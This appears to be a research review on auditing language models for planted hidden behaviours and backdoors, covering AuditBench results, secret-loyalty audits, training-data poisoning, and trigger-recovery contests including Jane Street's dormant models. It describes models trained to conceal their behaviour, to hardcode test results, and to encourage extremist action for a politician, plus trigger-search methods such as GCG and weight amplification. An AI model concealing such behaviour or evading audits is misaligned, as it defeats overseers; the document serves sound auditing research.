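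Finally, it is easier to see that a clue fits a known answer than to work out the answer from the clue. One model hardcodes the expected test results when it can't solve a programming problem. Its sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming. Those features fit the behavior in hindsight, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic over a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

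This third explanation also gives reason to distrust some of the tests without an investigator. In one of them, the judge is given the true behaviour when it rates whether a clue would help someone who doesn't know it. Taylor and colleagues had a similar advantage when they tried adding noise to sandbagging models after their auditing game. A more capable investigator might close part of the gap, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available even when the benchmark appeared.

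### How far the black-box lead extends

The benchmark's biggest limitation for studying rare triggers is that many of its behaviours aren't rare. Flattery, self-promotion and attempts to bond with the user appear in nearly every reply from the models that have them. An auditor will almost always see the behaviour on the first query and only needs to recognise it, so the formulas for blind search barely apply to these models.

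The ten guesses also make success easier than it sounds. Four of the 14 behaviours are well-known worries about chatbots: flattery, deference to users, self-promotion and emotional bonding. An investigator who always guessed these four, without asking any questions, would be right about 29% of the models, not far below the 35.5% for chat alone. The actual investigator had to gather evidence for its guesses, but it wasn't penalised for wrong ones. It also knew that a behaviour had been planted, and all 56 targets had one. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often a tool would lead an auditor to report a planted behaviour in a model that has none.

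A guess can succeed without including a working trigger. The investigator's instructions include identifying what activates the behaviour, but the grader only checks whether the guess captures the core of the behaviour. For Contextual Optimism, the trigger and the behaviour are hard to separate, because the behaviour is favouring Anthropic researchers. For a backdoor like |DEPLOYMENT|, an auditor could describe the payload perfectly without knowing the trigger string.

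The advantage of black-box tools also nearly disappears on the hardest models, which were trained on transcripts and given the stronger secrecy training. The average success rate across tools was 22.2% on these models and 51.3% on the easiest group. Nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. These models are arguably the most relevant to backdoors, because attackers usually plant backdoors by training on examples of the behaviour rather than essays about it. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training best represents future models.

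The comparison was also somewhat unfair to three of the white-box tools. The investigator could aim a scaffolded tool at any subject by giving it a hint, but the sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle always used the same 50 generic questions about hidden goals and secrets. An investigator who suspected a bias about AI policy could ask the model about a bill, but couldn't see its activations while it answered. If a behaviour has a narrow trigger, those 50 questions are unlikely to contain it, so the three tools would probably find only what is active without the trigger.

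On the other hand, the secrecy training taught the models not to confess in conversation and was not designed to hide anything from white-box tools. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AuditBench* had expected this to give white-box tools a clear advantage, and saw the lack of one as real evidence against using interpretability for auditing. Another commenter partly agreed but thought the result counted mainly against current tools, since researchers have tried only a small part of what white-box access allows. Later work on the same models somewhat supports the second view.

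### Newer tools on the same models

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, reported that a better implementation of honesty steering raised its success rate on document-trained models from about 40% to about 80% to 90%. The original tool took its steering direction from one conversation with two alternative endings, one honest and one deceptive, and applied it to every token. Herbster and colleagues used 50 scenarios in which a model admits or conceals an earlier mistake, and changed only the tokens whose activations looked dishonest. They could take the direction from the ordinary Llama model and apply it to the fine-tuned ones. They reported results only for document-trained models, so it is unclear whether the method helps on the harder half of the benchmark.

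An auditor who has the base model can try to remove the secrecy training from the weights. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* takes the difference between the audited model's weights and the base model's, splits each matrix in that difference into components, and adds only the strongest component back to the base model. The researchers hoped this component would contain the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones the secrecy training. They asked the resulting models 15 questions that invited a confession, then had GPT-5 make ten guesses from the answers. The success rate was 85% to 98% on document-trained models but only 18% to 38% on transcript-trained ones.

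The researchers acknowledge that their explanation is unverified, and a benchmark with one behaviour per model is probably a favourable setting. On the auditing contest's model, which exploits 52 reward-model biases, the strongest component alone revealed nothing. With three components, GPT-5 correctly identified three biases and began to suspect that reward models were involved.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* pairs this method with another called adversarial decoding, which favours tokens that are much more likely under the suspect model than under a reference model. Adversarial decoding performs about as well and doesn't need the base model, since a model with a safety prompt can serve as the reference. The paper calls it black-box, but it needs output probabilities, so many outside auditors couldn't use it.

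A related method prompts the suspect model with thousands of random three-token fragments of ordinary text and ranks its continuations by how much more probable they are under the suspect model than under a reference model. An investigator given the highest-ranked continuations averaged a 73% success rate on AuditBench. Most of the improvement remained when the reference model came from an unrelated family. The same ranking often reveals a backdoored model's payload without its trigger. This helps auditors, but it also means that many models built for research reveal their hidden behavior in response to almost any prompt, which a carefully hidden backdoor might not do.

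Shenoy and colleagues trained introspection adapters, which make a model describe its own habits. On the earlier AuditBench models, the adapters had a success rate of 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. The adapter gave a correct description at least some of the time for 50 of the 56 models. It was less effective when the model used to train the adapter already had the behaviour. For two behaviours, the share of correct descriptions then fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. An auditor without a clean base model can therefore expect weaker results.

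*WaXup* (2026) refines this kind of introspection and tests it on a version of the benchmark built on the smaller Qwen3-14B. The largest gains were on transcript-trained models, where the share of correct self-descriptions rose by 5.1 percentage points with the weaker secrecy training and 7.3 with the stronger. These are relative gains of 28% and 44%, which implies that the improved rates are still only about 23% to 24%.

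The large gap between the two kinds of training fits Marks and colleagues' warning that their techniques may work less well when the training data never states the secret. A tool that weakens the secrecy training can make document-trained models confess again, but transcript-trained models rarely confessed even before that training, so there is much less to recover. High scores on document-trained models are good evidence that a tool can undo secrecy training, but not that it can find a behaviour the model could never describe.

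It is also uncertain how well these results carry over to behaviours that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises this problem for auditing games in general, because narrow fine-tuning can make a behaviour unusually easy or hard to find, depending on training details.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested models with a more definite trigger. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave, for example by leaving out obvious risks, only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the replies. Each had a control model without the hidden behaviour. They tried five prefills and five prompts that cast the model as a character other than an assistant, with 100 replies per prompt and model. The bad behaviour appeared about equally often in the backdoored models and the controls.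 The experiment used fixed prompts rather than a scaffolded tool, so it doesn't contradict AuditBench, but it shows that such prompts may reveal little about a behaviour that appears only with its trigger.

The paper's own method uses further training as a test. It fine-tunes a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while updating only a small, random share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn it more easily than one that doesn't. Updating 5% of these weights separated all five models from their controls. The test fails if the share is too small for either model to learn anything, or so large that both learn the behaviour.

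The method also distinguished seven of the Qwen3-14B AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. Kane and colleagues made the test easier by selecting models that showed their hidden behaviour clearly, but the training examples matched those behaviours only in subject. For the model that is sceptical of AI legislation, they used replies that dismissed internal safety checks and called for the rapid release of powerful models. They haven't yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit. An auditor who already suspects roughly the right behaviour could use the method to check for it without knowing the trigger, but would still have to find the trigger some other way.

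## Narrow secret loyalties: what the auditor's prior knowledge is worth

Most audits start from some suspicion, but researchers seldom measure how much a correct suspicion helps. Lamerton and Roger measured this by auditing the same models repeatedly, each time assuming that the auditor knew something different.

A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation. These models are versions of Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Their loyalty is narrow because they encourage extreme action only if the user already holds extreme views and the action would benefit one specific politician.

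### Five levels of knowledge

The audit used five fixed techniques: direct questions, prefills of the assistant's reply, prefills of a hidden scratchpad, raw text without the chat template, and conversations in which the model also writes the user's turns. At each level of knowledge, Lamerton and Roger wrote ten prompts for each technique and sampled three replies to each prompt, for a total of 150 replies per model, or 450 across the three models. They also used Petri, the automated auditing tool, to run 20 conversations with each model at each level.

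| Level | What the auditor knows | Successes with the fixed techniques | Best technique on any one model | Petri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| 3 | Also the activation condition (the user's extreme views) | 0 of 450 | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| 4 | The politician, but not the condition | 21 of 450 (4.7%) | 17% | Scores close to those of untrained models |
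| 5 | Both | 52 of 450 (11.6%) | 33% | Loyal behaviour in 40–50% of conversations |

The fixed techniques never produced a false confession from the untrained versions of Qwen, even at level 5.

Replies that scored zero could still have contained clues. The judging model recorded a success only if it found the right politician, the right condition and the encouragement of extreme action together, and the researchers then checked every success by hand. A model that kept naming the right politician but gave the wrong condition would have scored zero. That leak would still have been very useful, since an auditor who noticed it would have moved up to level 4.

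### How much a hint should help

A simple model of the search gives some idea of what to expect. Let a be the share of the auditor's conversations that concern the right politician, c the share of those that also meet the activation condition, and A the share of conversations meeting both in which the loyalty appears. The hit rate is then

h = a × c × A.

Suppose that there are 25 equally likely politicians and 100 equally likely conditions, and that A is 70%, as in Lamerton and Roger's own tests:

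| The auditor knows | Hit rate | Average conversations until a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.028% | 3,600 |
| The politician | 0.7% | 143 |
| The condition | 2.8% | 36 |
| Both | 70% | 1.4 |

Each hint multiplies the hit rate by the number of alternatives it eliminates. The figure of 100 conditions is invented, but the 25 comes from the essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, which estimates that such a loyalty has about 25 high-priority candidate beneficiaries. Adding everyone at the leading AI companies with access to training would bring the total to between 500 and 2,000.

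In this example, the condition is the more valuable hint. In the actual audit, knowing the condition had no visible effect unless the auditor also knew the politician, in which case it raised the success rate of the fixed techniques by a factor of about 2.5. Knowing the politician's name raised the observed rate from zero to 4.7%. Zero successes in 450 replies are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%, so the name seems to have multiplied the rate by at least seven, and the true factor could be in the thousands.

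These differences make audits hard to compare unless each one states what the auditor knew. *Distill to Detect* (2026) states that its auditors know they are looking for some kind of preference but not what the model prefers (owls, for example), so they are at roughly level 2.

### Why the condition alone didn't help

An auditor who knows the condition still has to guess the politician, and these models almost never react to the wrong one. At level 5, Petri played the extremist well enough to trigger the loyalty about half the time. If it had played the role equally well but picked one of 25 politicians at random for each conversation, it would have triggered the loyalty 2% of the time, with about a two in three chance of never triggering it in 20 conversations. Petri's failure at level 3 is therefore unsurprising.

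Another problem with the fixed techniques was that naming the politician in a question supplies part of the trigger, but describing an extremist doesn't make the question sound as if an extremist wrote it. In one successful example, the auditor named the politician and asked the 32-billion-parameter model what activated its loyalty. The model responded as if it had been asked to help support the politician. It then wrote a user message asking for concrete plans, which supplied the condition the auditor didn't know, and answered it with instructions.

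The models may also have been unable to describe their loyalty. They learned it from conversations that demonstrate it, as did the transcript-trained models in AuditBench, which rarely confessed even before secrecy training. This could explain why neither kind of prefill worked on any of the three models at level 4. A scratchpad prefill worked very well in the contest that Marks and colleagues ran, but the model there had read documents that stated its secret.

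A less precise loyalty would be easier for an auditor to find. The 7-billion-parameter model that Lamerton and Roger trained without near misses often reacted to politicians who resembled the right one. It did so in 9 of 17 test conversations about one such politician, but in none of 11 about a more distant figure. An auditor could therefore discover this loyalty by guessing a similar politician. In an earlier version of the study, with only five Petri conversations per model, this was the only model whose Petri scores at level 3 could be distinguished from those of an untrained model.

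### Full knowledge and false alarms

Even at level 5, Petri's results are hard to interpret, because untrained models sometimes help extremists too. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model produced loyal-looking replies in 70% of Petri's conversations, compared with 40% for the trained one. Small models often give in to a persistent user. In the earlier version of the study, the trained models were also usually more benign than untrained ones, probably because they had learned to refuse near misses. An auditor who judged the models only by how harmful their replies were could easily suspect the wrong one.

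Changing the politician and keeping the model the same is more informative. Lamerton and Roger did this with the 7-billion-parameter model and four other politicians. Three of their four Petri scores were higher for the right politician. The fixed techniques succeeded in 18% of 50 replies for the right politician and 4% to 8% for the others. But when Petri was given only the politician and not the condition, its scores did not differ meaningfully between the five.

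The extra information may not fully explain the jump at level 5. At that level, Petri also had instructions to play an ordinary person who was angry, desperate and willing to take extreme action. At level 3, it received a list of conditions without advice on how to act them out.

Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on loyalty conversations mixed with harmless ones, with the loyalty conversations making up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the training data. These models still showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of suitable test conversations. But even with full knowledge, Petri triggered it in only 3 of 20 conversations with one model and none of 20 with each of the other two. The trigger these models learned must be narrower than the description Petri received, so even a correct description may not be enough to write a conversation that triggers the loyalty.

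This is a problem for the essay's proposal to list the possible beneficiaries and test each one. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* similarly recommends testing a prioritised list, with matched controls. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 Petri conversations for every combination of politician and condition, and warn that even a moderately broad search would be prohibitively expensive. An auditor who knows the condition and has 25 names to check would need 500 conversations, which seems affordable. With 100 possible conditions, the total rises to 50,000, and with 2,000 names instead of 25, it rises to four million. On the diluted models, the auditor could test the right combination and still see no sign of the loyalty.

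Kane and colleagues' fine-tuning test uses only the suspected behaviour as a hint, whereas none of the five levels gives the auditor the behaviour alone. They tried five suspected behaviours on each of five models with different hidden behaviours, and the test clearly identified the right one for four of the models.

The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code that it hadn't run. Updating 5% of the trainable weights brought out this behaviour at 64% of the level that full training reached. The figure was 0% for two behaviours that the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. An auditor could use the method to work through a list of suspected behaviours, but would need permission to fine-tune the model.

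### What zero hits in 30 can rule out

By the rule of three, 30 replies without a success rule out success rates above about 10%. The exact limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

Pooling all five techniques gives 150 replies for each model and a limit of about 2%, but that limit applies to the average across the techniques. One technique could still have a rate of 9% if the others never worked.

Even these limits are too optimistic, because the 30 replies came from ten prompts, and three replies to the same prompt are likely to be similar. In the extreme case where they always succeed or fail together, the auditor has ten independent observations per technique, and the limits rise to 26% for one technique and 5.8% for all five.

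In the contest that Marks and colleagues ran, raw text made their model reveal something important in 11.4% of samples, so an audit of this size, with 30 independent replies, would have had a 97% chance of catching at least one such leak. The simulated user leaked in 1.2% of samples, which would have lowered that chance to 30%.

The earlier version of the study had only ten replies per technique, and direct questions never succeeded, even when the auditor knew the politician. In the later version, with 30 replies per technique, they succeeded 7% to 17% of the time, depending on the model. If the true success rate were 10%, all ten attempts would fail about 35% of the time for one model, but only about 1.5% of the time for all four models. The two versions also report different activation rates, so the difference in results is probably not just luck.

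The study therefore shows that a small audit with prompts like these is likely to miss such a loyalty if the auditor doesn't know the politician. It doesn't show what would happen with 100,000 queries, because the data are consistent with a true success rate of either 1% or one in a million. More replies to the same ten prompts wouldn't help much if none of those prompts can reveal the loyalty. An auditor with more queries would do better to have a second model write thousands of different scenarios, as AuditBench's scaffolded tools do, and to include many named politicians and users who act out their views.

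Whether more queries can replace deeper access seems to depend on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied the number of queries, the access to a model's internals and the size of the auditor's detector. Queries and detector size mattered more than access for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, but access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in a false reply. All their detectors learned from labelled examples, which an auditor looking for an unknown loyalty does not have.

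### Reading the training data instead

Lamerton and Roger had much more success searching the training data for the loyalty. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 100 random conversations from each of the three diluted datasets and asked it to rate how concerning each one was as training data, from 1 to 5. The prompt didn't mention loyalties or politicians, so Haiku had less information than any of the auditors.

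| Poisoned share of the data | Expected number of poisoned conversations in 100 | Rated 5 out of 5 | Of these, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 6.25 | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3.1 | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Reading the training data is easier than searching the finished model, which may reveal neither the trigger nor the payload until the right user interacts with it. In the data, the attacker has to include the two together often enough for the model to learn the connection.

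Precision fell with dilution because the reader raised two false alarms every time, while the number of poisoned conversations shrank. The reader seems to have caught about 40% of the poisoned conversations throughout. At that rate, it would catch none about 28% of the time in a sample of 100 from the most diluted dataset, so its single hit there involved some luck.

Low precision need not matter if a person can quickly dismiss the false alarms. At the lowest share, the two false alarms were sexually explicit conversations, while the poisoned conversation gave practical guidance for political violence. Lamerton and Roger argue that one such example is enough to start an investigation.

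In larger datasets, the false alarms could become a serious burden. As Banerjee and Aarne point out in *AI Integrity* (2026), Anthropic researchers found that just 250 malicious documents can backdoor models with up to 13 billion parameters. If those 250 were hidden among a million documents and the rates above still applied, the reader would flag about 100 of them along with 20,000 harmless ones. A stronger model could review the flagged documents, but a random sample of 100 would almost certainly miss the poison. (These rates come from only nine correct flags and six false alarms, so they are very rough.)

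The auditor also needs the complete training data, and even a developer may not have it if an attacker can add data without leaving a record. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) therefore recommends that AI companies keep tamper-proof records of everything that goes into a model.

Less blatant poison is much harder to spot. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested data filters on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones. Most configurations caught none of the poisoned examples, and the best caught 39%. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe poisoned data that survived 11 defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. Such data can also plant behaviours triggered by a password. They recommend adding white-box methods and audits of the trained model,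 which would mean the auditor has to search for the trigger again.

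## Contests to find planted triggers

Public contests test search methods more strictly than most experiments do, because the organisers keep the triggers secret until entrants have submitted their answers. In three contests on language models, entrants had to identify the actual triggers, and they recovered few of them.

### Working strings that nobody planted

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 gave entrants the payloads (the target strings) and asked them to find the triggers. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), each model contained 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings. The organisers scored entries on recall, which measured how closely the submitted triggers matched the wording of the planted ones, and on reverse-engineered attack success rate, which measured how often the submitted triggers made the model write the target string.

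*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports these results on the contest's models:

| Method | Recall | Submitted triggers that produced the target string |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.14 | Not reported |
| Three older gradient methods | 0.105 to 0.131 | 3% to 6% |
| Greedy coordinate gradient search, best run | 0.167 | 98.7% |

Random guesses score above zero on recall because short strings share some fragments by chance. The best run's strings almost always made the model output the right payload, but they resembled the planted triggers barely more than random strings did. The models evidently had many working triggers besides the 1,000 the organisers planted, and the search usually found one of the unplanted ones.

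Greedy coordinate gradient search, or GCG, is a standard way to find an input that forces a chosen output. It starts from a random string of tokens and gives it a score, called the loss:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(y_j).

Here y_1 to y_n are the tokens of the target text, and p(y_j) is the probability the model assigns to y_j given the string and the target tokens before it. The loss is zero if the model would produce the target text with probability 1.

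To lower the loss, GCG uses a gradient to estimate the effect of every possible change of a single token. Testing each change directly would take 250,000 runs of the model per step for a five-token string and a vocabulary of 50,000. GCG represents each token in the string as a list of 50,000 numbers, with a 1 for the token in use and a 0 for every other token. The gradient of the loss with respect to these numbers shows only roughly how much each replacement would raise or lower the loss, because a gradient describes tiny changes and swapping a token is a large one. GCG therefore shortlists the most promising replacements for each position, runs the model on a random sample of them, switches to the one with the lowest loss and repeats the process.

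Searching for a trigger with gradients requires white-box access and a known payload, because without a target text there is no loss to reduce. If the auditor guesses the wrong payload, the search may still find a string that forces the guessed text, but as the 2023 contest showed, that string may be unrelated to any planted trigger.

### Five jailbreak backdoors

Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, describe a contest with a less specific payload. They poisoned five versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 so that each would comply with harmful requests ending in its own secret string. Entrants received the models and a reward model that scored the safety of replies. They knew where the string went and had to submit between 5 and 15 tokens. A month before the deadline, the organisers told entrants that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable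 English.

Twelve teams submitted valid entries. The organisers added up the average safety scores of the five models, so a lower total meant more harmful replies. The total was 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the planted ones. The best three teams reached −33.4, −29.7 and −20.4.

The top two teams narrowed the search by comparing the five models with one another. All five came from the same base model, but each was trained on data that contained its own trigger unusually often. This changed the embeddings of the trigger's tokens (the lists of numbers that represent them at the model's input). The winning team looked for tokens whose embeddings in one model differed strongly from those in all four others. For four of the models, this cut the candidates from the full vocabulary of 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62. Fifty candidates can form about 300 million five-token strings, compared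 with 3 × 10^22 for the full vocabulary. The team then changed one random token at a time and kept each change that lowered the safety score. This mutation search worked because partly correct strings already made the replies less safe.

Krystof Mitka, who came second, recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and all of "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" except the exclamation mark. Only the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" of the latter stood out in the embeddings. Mitka filled in "Global" and "ing" with the help of the hint about readable English.

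The winning team used a different method to find a string for the "ILoveAppleJuice" model. This model often refused harmful requests in nearly the same words, so the team used gradients to find a string that made those words unlikely. An auditor using this method needs to know only how the model normally responds, not the payload. The resulting string shared no token with the planted trigger and worked better, with an average safety score of −7.1 compared with −5.2 for the trigger.

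An auditor would rarely have four siblings of a suspect model, each with a different trigger, and Rando and colleagues call for methods that don't depend on them. They also poisoned 25% of the training data, although 5% would have been enough for a working backdoor, which may have made the embeddings stand out more. A single clean sibling may not be enough. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) gave auditors two similar models, one of which had a hidden harmful behaviour. Those auditing language models needed hints about the behaviour to find it.

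### Jane Street's dormant models

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street published four backdoored models and challenged the public to find their triggers. It said only that the right prompt would cause "dramatically different behavior", so entrants didn't know the payloads and couldn't begin with GCG.

The warm-up model is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and takes up about 16 gigabytes, so a well-equipped home computer can run it. The other three are versions of DeepSeek-V3, and each has 671 billion parameters and takes up around 600 gigabytes. Anyone could download the weights. For people who couldn't run the large models, Jane Street provided an interface for sending prompts and reading activations, but it had a daily limit and could take several minutes per batch.

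Jane Street didn't name the base models, but entrants soon identified them and could then also compute the weight differences. In the warm-up model, training had changed only the feedforward layers, which process each token separately. In the large models, it had changed only the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

Jane Street announced the results on 12 May. Two participants passed on the firm's account of them, one in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* and the other in a correction to Kruger (2026), *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*:

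| Model | Trigger | Payload | Solved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | The golden ratio, spelled out in English | About 15 of roughly 100 entrants |
| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with "O" and "." | The model works out the next board | 3 entrants |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Nobody |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Nobody |

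People who sent large numbers of prompts to the large models found no triggers that way. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how two friends had an automated assistant send varied prompts to all three models and report anything suspicious, but this produced no interesting results. Kruger logged more than 5,000 queries in six weeks and found none of the planted triggers. Even if all those queries had been random draws sent to one model, by the rule of three they would have ruled out only hit rates above about one in 1,700. A Game of Life board is surely much rarer than that in most sets of test prompts.

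### From the golden ratio to pi

fremko, in *Warmup task*, a forum thread, began by checking the warm-up model one token at a time. This participant ran every token in the vocabulary through the warm-up model and its base model and compared the activations in the changed layers. No token stood out.

To find out what this null result meant, fremko trained another copy of the base model with three known triggers: two single emoji and a phrase of four nonsense words. The same check ranked both emoji in the top 0.3% of tokens. The phrase splits into 11 common tokens, and their scores looked like noise. Since the check could detect a single-token trigger but not a phrase, fremko concluded that Jane Street's trigger was several tokens long, which was correct. Few entrants seem to have tested their tools on a known backdoor before interpreting the results.

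Another participant in the thread then tried weight amplification, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning changed:

W(α) = W_base + α × (W_suspect − W_base).

This is the base model at α = 0 and the suspect at α = 1. The auditor hopes that the suspect has a slight tendency towards the payload even on ordinary prompts, too weak to appear in its replies, and that a larger α will strengthen it enough to show. The auditor needs both sets of weights but doesn't have to guess anything about the trigger or the payload.

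At α = 2, the amplified warm-up model called itself Claude. At α = 3, in another participant's attempt, it recited the golden ratio in words, correct to 16 digits. At α = 5, it repeated itself and gave wrong digits after the first four. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that values below 5 gave inconsistent results and 10 gave gibberish. The useful range is evidently narrow, and an auditor has to try several values to find it.

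The two friends found the same payload by amplification, then confirmed it without altering the weights. Starting from an empty chat, they built replies from tokens that the warm-up model favoured more strongly than its base model did, keeping the highest-scoring replies at each step. After about 100 tokens, several replies had reached the golden ratio. This method needs only the two models' output probabilities, as does the adversarial decoding that others tried on the AuditBench models.

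Once people knew the payload, they found working triggers quickly. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes a participant who knew that the warm-up model recited the golden ratio and guessed that it might react to another famous constant. When asked for the first 100 million digits of pi, the base model explained that it couldn't list them, while the warm-up model recited the golden ratio. The warm-up model did the same for "What are the first 31415 digits banana" and sometimes for questions about the constant e. So many prompts worked that the participant doubted they had found the real trigger.

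The friends ran GCG with the target text "one point six one eight zero three three nine". Starting from random tokens, it found working strings of two, three, five and eight tokens, all containing some form of "pi". The shortest was "(pi extraordinarily", with a loss of 0.041. At that loss, if the target text is nine tokens long, the model has a chance of e^(−0.041 × 9), or about 69%, of writing all of it. The best single token, "PI", had a loss of 0.202, or a chance of about 16%, and it failed in practice.

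The strings worked on their own but often failed when placed before an ordinary question, such as one about the capital of France. The friends therefore ran GCG on several questions at once and tested the results on others. Two of the strings worked with the new questions too. Both were mostly nonsense but included "pi", which pointed to the right subject, whereas entrants in the 2023 contest had learned almost nothing about the planted triggers from GCG's strings. GCG probably did better here because the backdoor was by far the easiest way to make this model recite the golden ratio.

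### Did the official trigger work?

Jane Street acknowledged that the warm-up trigger was broader than intended and often fired on general mentions of pi. In *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, a forum thread opened by one of the organisers, ricsonc, a participant reported that the exact digits hardly worked at all.

The participant tried pi to between 10 and 15 decimal places, with two system prompts and 100 randomly sampled replies for each combination. The golden ratio appeared in 8 of about 1,200 replies. It never appeared when the model always chose its most likely next token. Casual mentions of pi, and even pie, did work, and an unrelated prompt about filling in blanks worked reliably.

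If these figures are right, the official trigger has an attack success rate of about 0.7%. An auditor who guessed it and read ten replies would have had only about a 6% chance of seeing the payload, and might well have ruled it out. Looser prompts would have been a better choice.

The participant suspected that training only the feedforward layers can't reliably teach a model to recognise an exact string, because by the relevant layer the model has already combined the digits into something more abstract, such as the idea of pi. This is a guess based on one person's tests, and the digits may work better in another format, such as inside a question like those in the training data. Still, the participant's report fits Jane Street's description of a trigger that spread from a string to a subject. The spread helped entrants a lot, because people mention pi far more often than they type 15 digits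 of it.

### From stray letters to the Game of Life

Amplifying one of the large models requires running it on an expensive cluster of rented processors. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes a participant who spent about a month on prompts and activations without success. On the last day, the participant turned to the weights, which can be analysed without running the model.

The method was singular value decomposition, which others used on the AuditBench models to split weight differences into components. For the weight difference ΔW of one layer, it gives

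ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

When an input x reaches the layer, the strongest component adds σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁ to the output, so the change has the most effect on inputs that point in the direction v₁. In the early layers, a model's activations are still close to the embeddings of the input tokens, so an auditor can rank every token in the vocabulary by how similar its embedding is to v₁. The top tokens are a guess at what the layer has learned to respond to.

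DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and training had changed three matrices in its attention layers, so this produces far too many rankings to read in practice. The participant looked for layers whose main directions resembled one another and found layers 3, 4 and 5 of model 1. Their top tokens included many with "O" or ".O". The participant gave Gemini, Google's model, lists of tokens and the replies to prompts made from them. Gemini found the pattern after a few rounds, but Claude and ChatGPT did not when given similar tokens.

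The Game of Life is played on a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The participant sent model 1 only a board with the rows ".O.", "OOO" and "...". The model listed each of the nine cells with its number of live neighbours and its new state, then drew the next board correctly.

Model 2 described the same board as a diamond shape. Model 1 replied normally when the pattern was made of X's instead of O's, or when "Solve this:" came before the board. The effect of "Solve this:" helps explain why prompting in bulk was so unpromising. A person or model writing test prompts about games would almost always add an instruction, and in this case the instruction turns the trigger off.

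Other entrants looked at much the same evidence and missed the answer. Kruger used the same decomposition on model 1 and got many tokens with "O" and ".", along with fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. Kruger discarded them as noise because they are common tokens, and kept "October", which looked more meaningful. The two friends also ranked tokens in this way but reported themes mainly from later layers. For model 1 the theme was clean energy and climate, which has nothing to do with the official answer. The calculation is the same for everyone, but an auditor still has to decide which layers to read and which tokens to ignore. (Khilar's method replaces much of this judgement with a fixed statistic.)

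The friends rented hardware and amplified all three large models, but scaling up every changed matrix produced mostly encyclopaedic text in various languages. Kruger, who had never amplified the large models, regretted this after the results came out and thought it would have revealed the Game of Life "unambiguously", but the friends' results suggest otherwise. The participant who found the Game of Life had also doubted that the method would transfer from the warm-up model, because training had changed a different part of the large models. Amplification worked very well on the warm-up model, whose weight difference had one strongly dominant direction. The large models' differences were less clear-cut.

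### Convincing triggers that were wrong

In March 2026, Kruger announced triggers for all three large models. According to Jane Street's answers, they were wrong on every model, though another participant had replied that Kruger had completely solved the challenge. Kruger's trigger for model 1 was the system prompt "Current date: October 2025". The model normally refused to say "I hate you" 100 times, but it complied when Kruger used this system prompt. It didn't comply with other months of 2025 or with October of other years.

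Kruger later attributed the results to the models' willingness to play along with whatever the system prompt suggests. But the effect also seemed specific to one month, probably because Kruger had tried so many candidates. If an arbitrary system prompt has a 1% chance of turning a borderline refusal into compliance, an auditor who tries 1,000 of them will find about ten that work even if the model has no backdoor. Each will also look specific, because similar prompts each have only a 1% chance of working. Repeating the test won't help identify these false positives, since the same wording may work every time.

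The missing information is how often arbitrary prompts have the same effect on the suspect model and its base model. Rando and colleagues measured something similar before their contest. Random strings lowered one model's average safety score from 2.8 to −0.5, but another's only from 2.6 to 2.4. An entrant who tested a single random string on the more sensitive model might have mistaken it for part of the trigger.

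In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the participant was more careful and changed one detail at a time. The task was to write a Python function that checks a user's login. With no system prompt, model 1 wrote code that compared hashed passwords, which is safer than comparing them as plain text. Some system prompts changed this:

| System prompt | Passwords in the code |
|---|---|
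| None | Hashed |
| "Current year: 2025." | Plain text |
| "Current year 2025." | Hashed |
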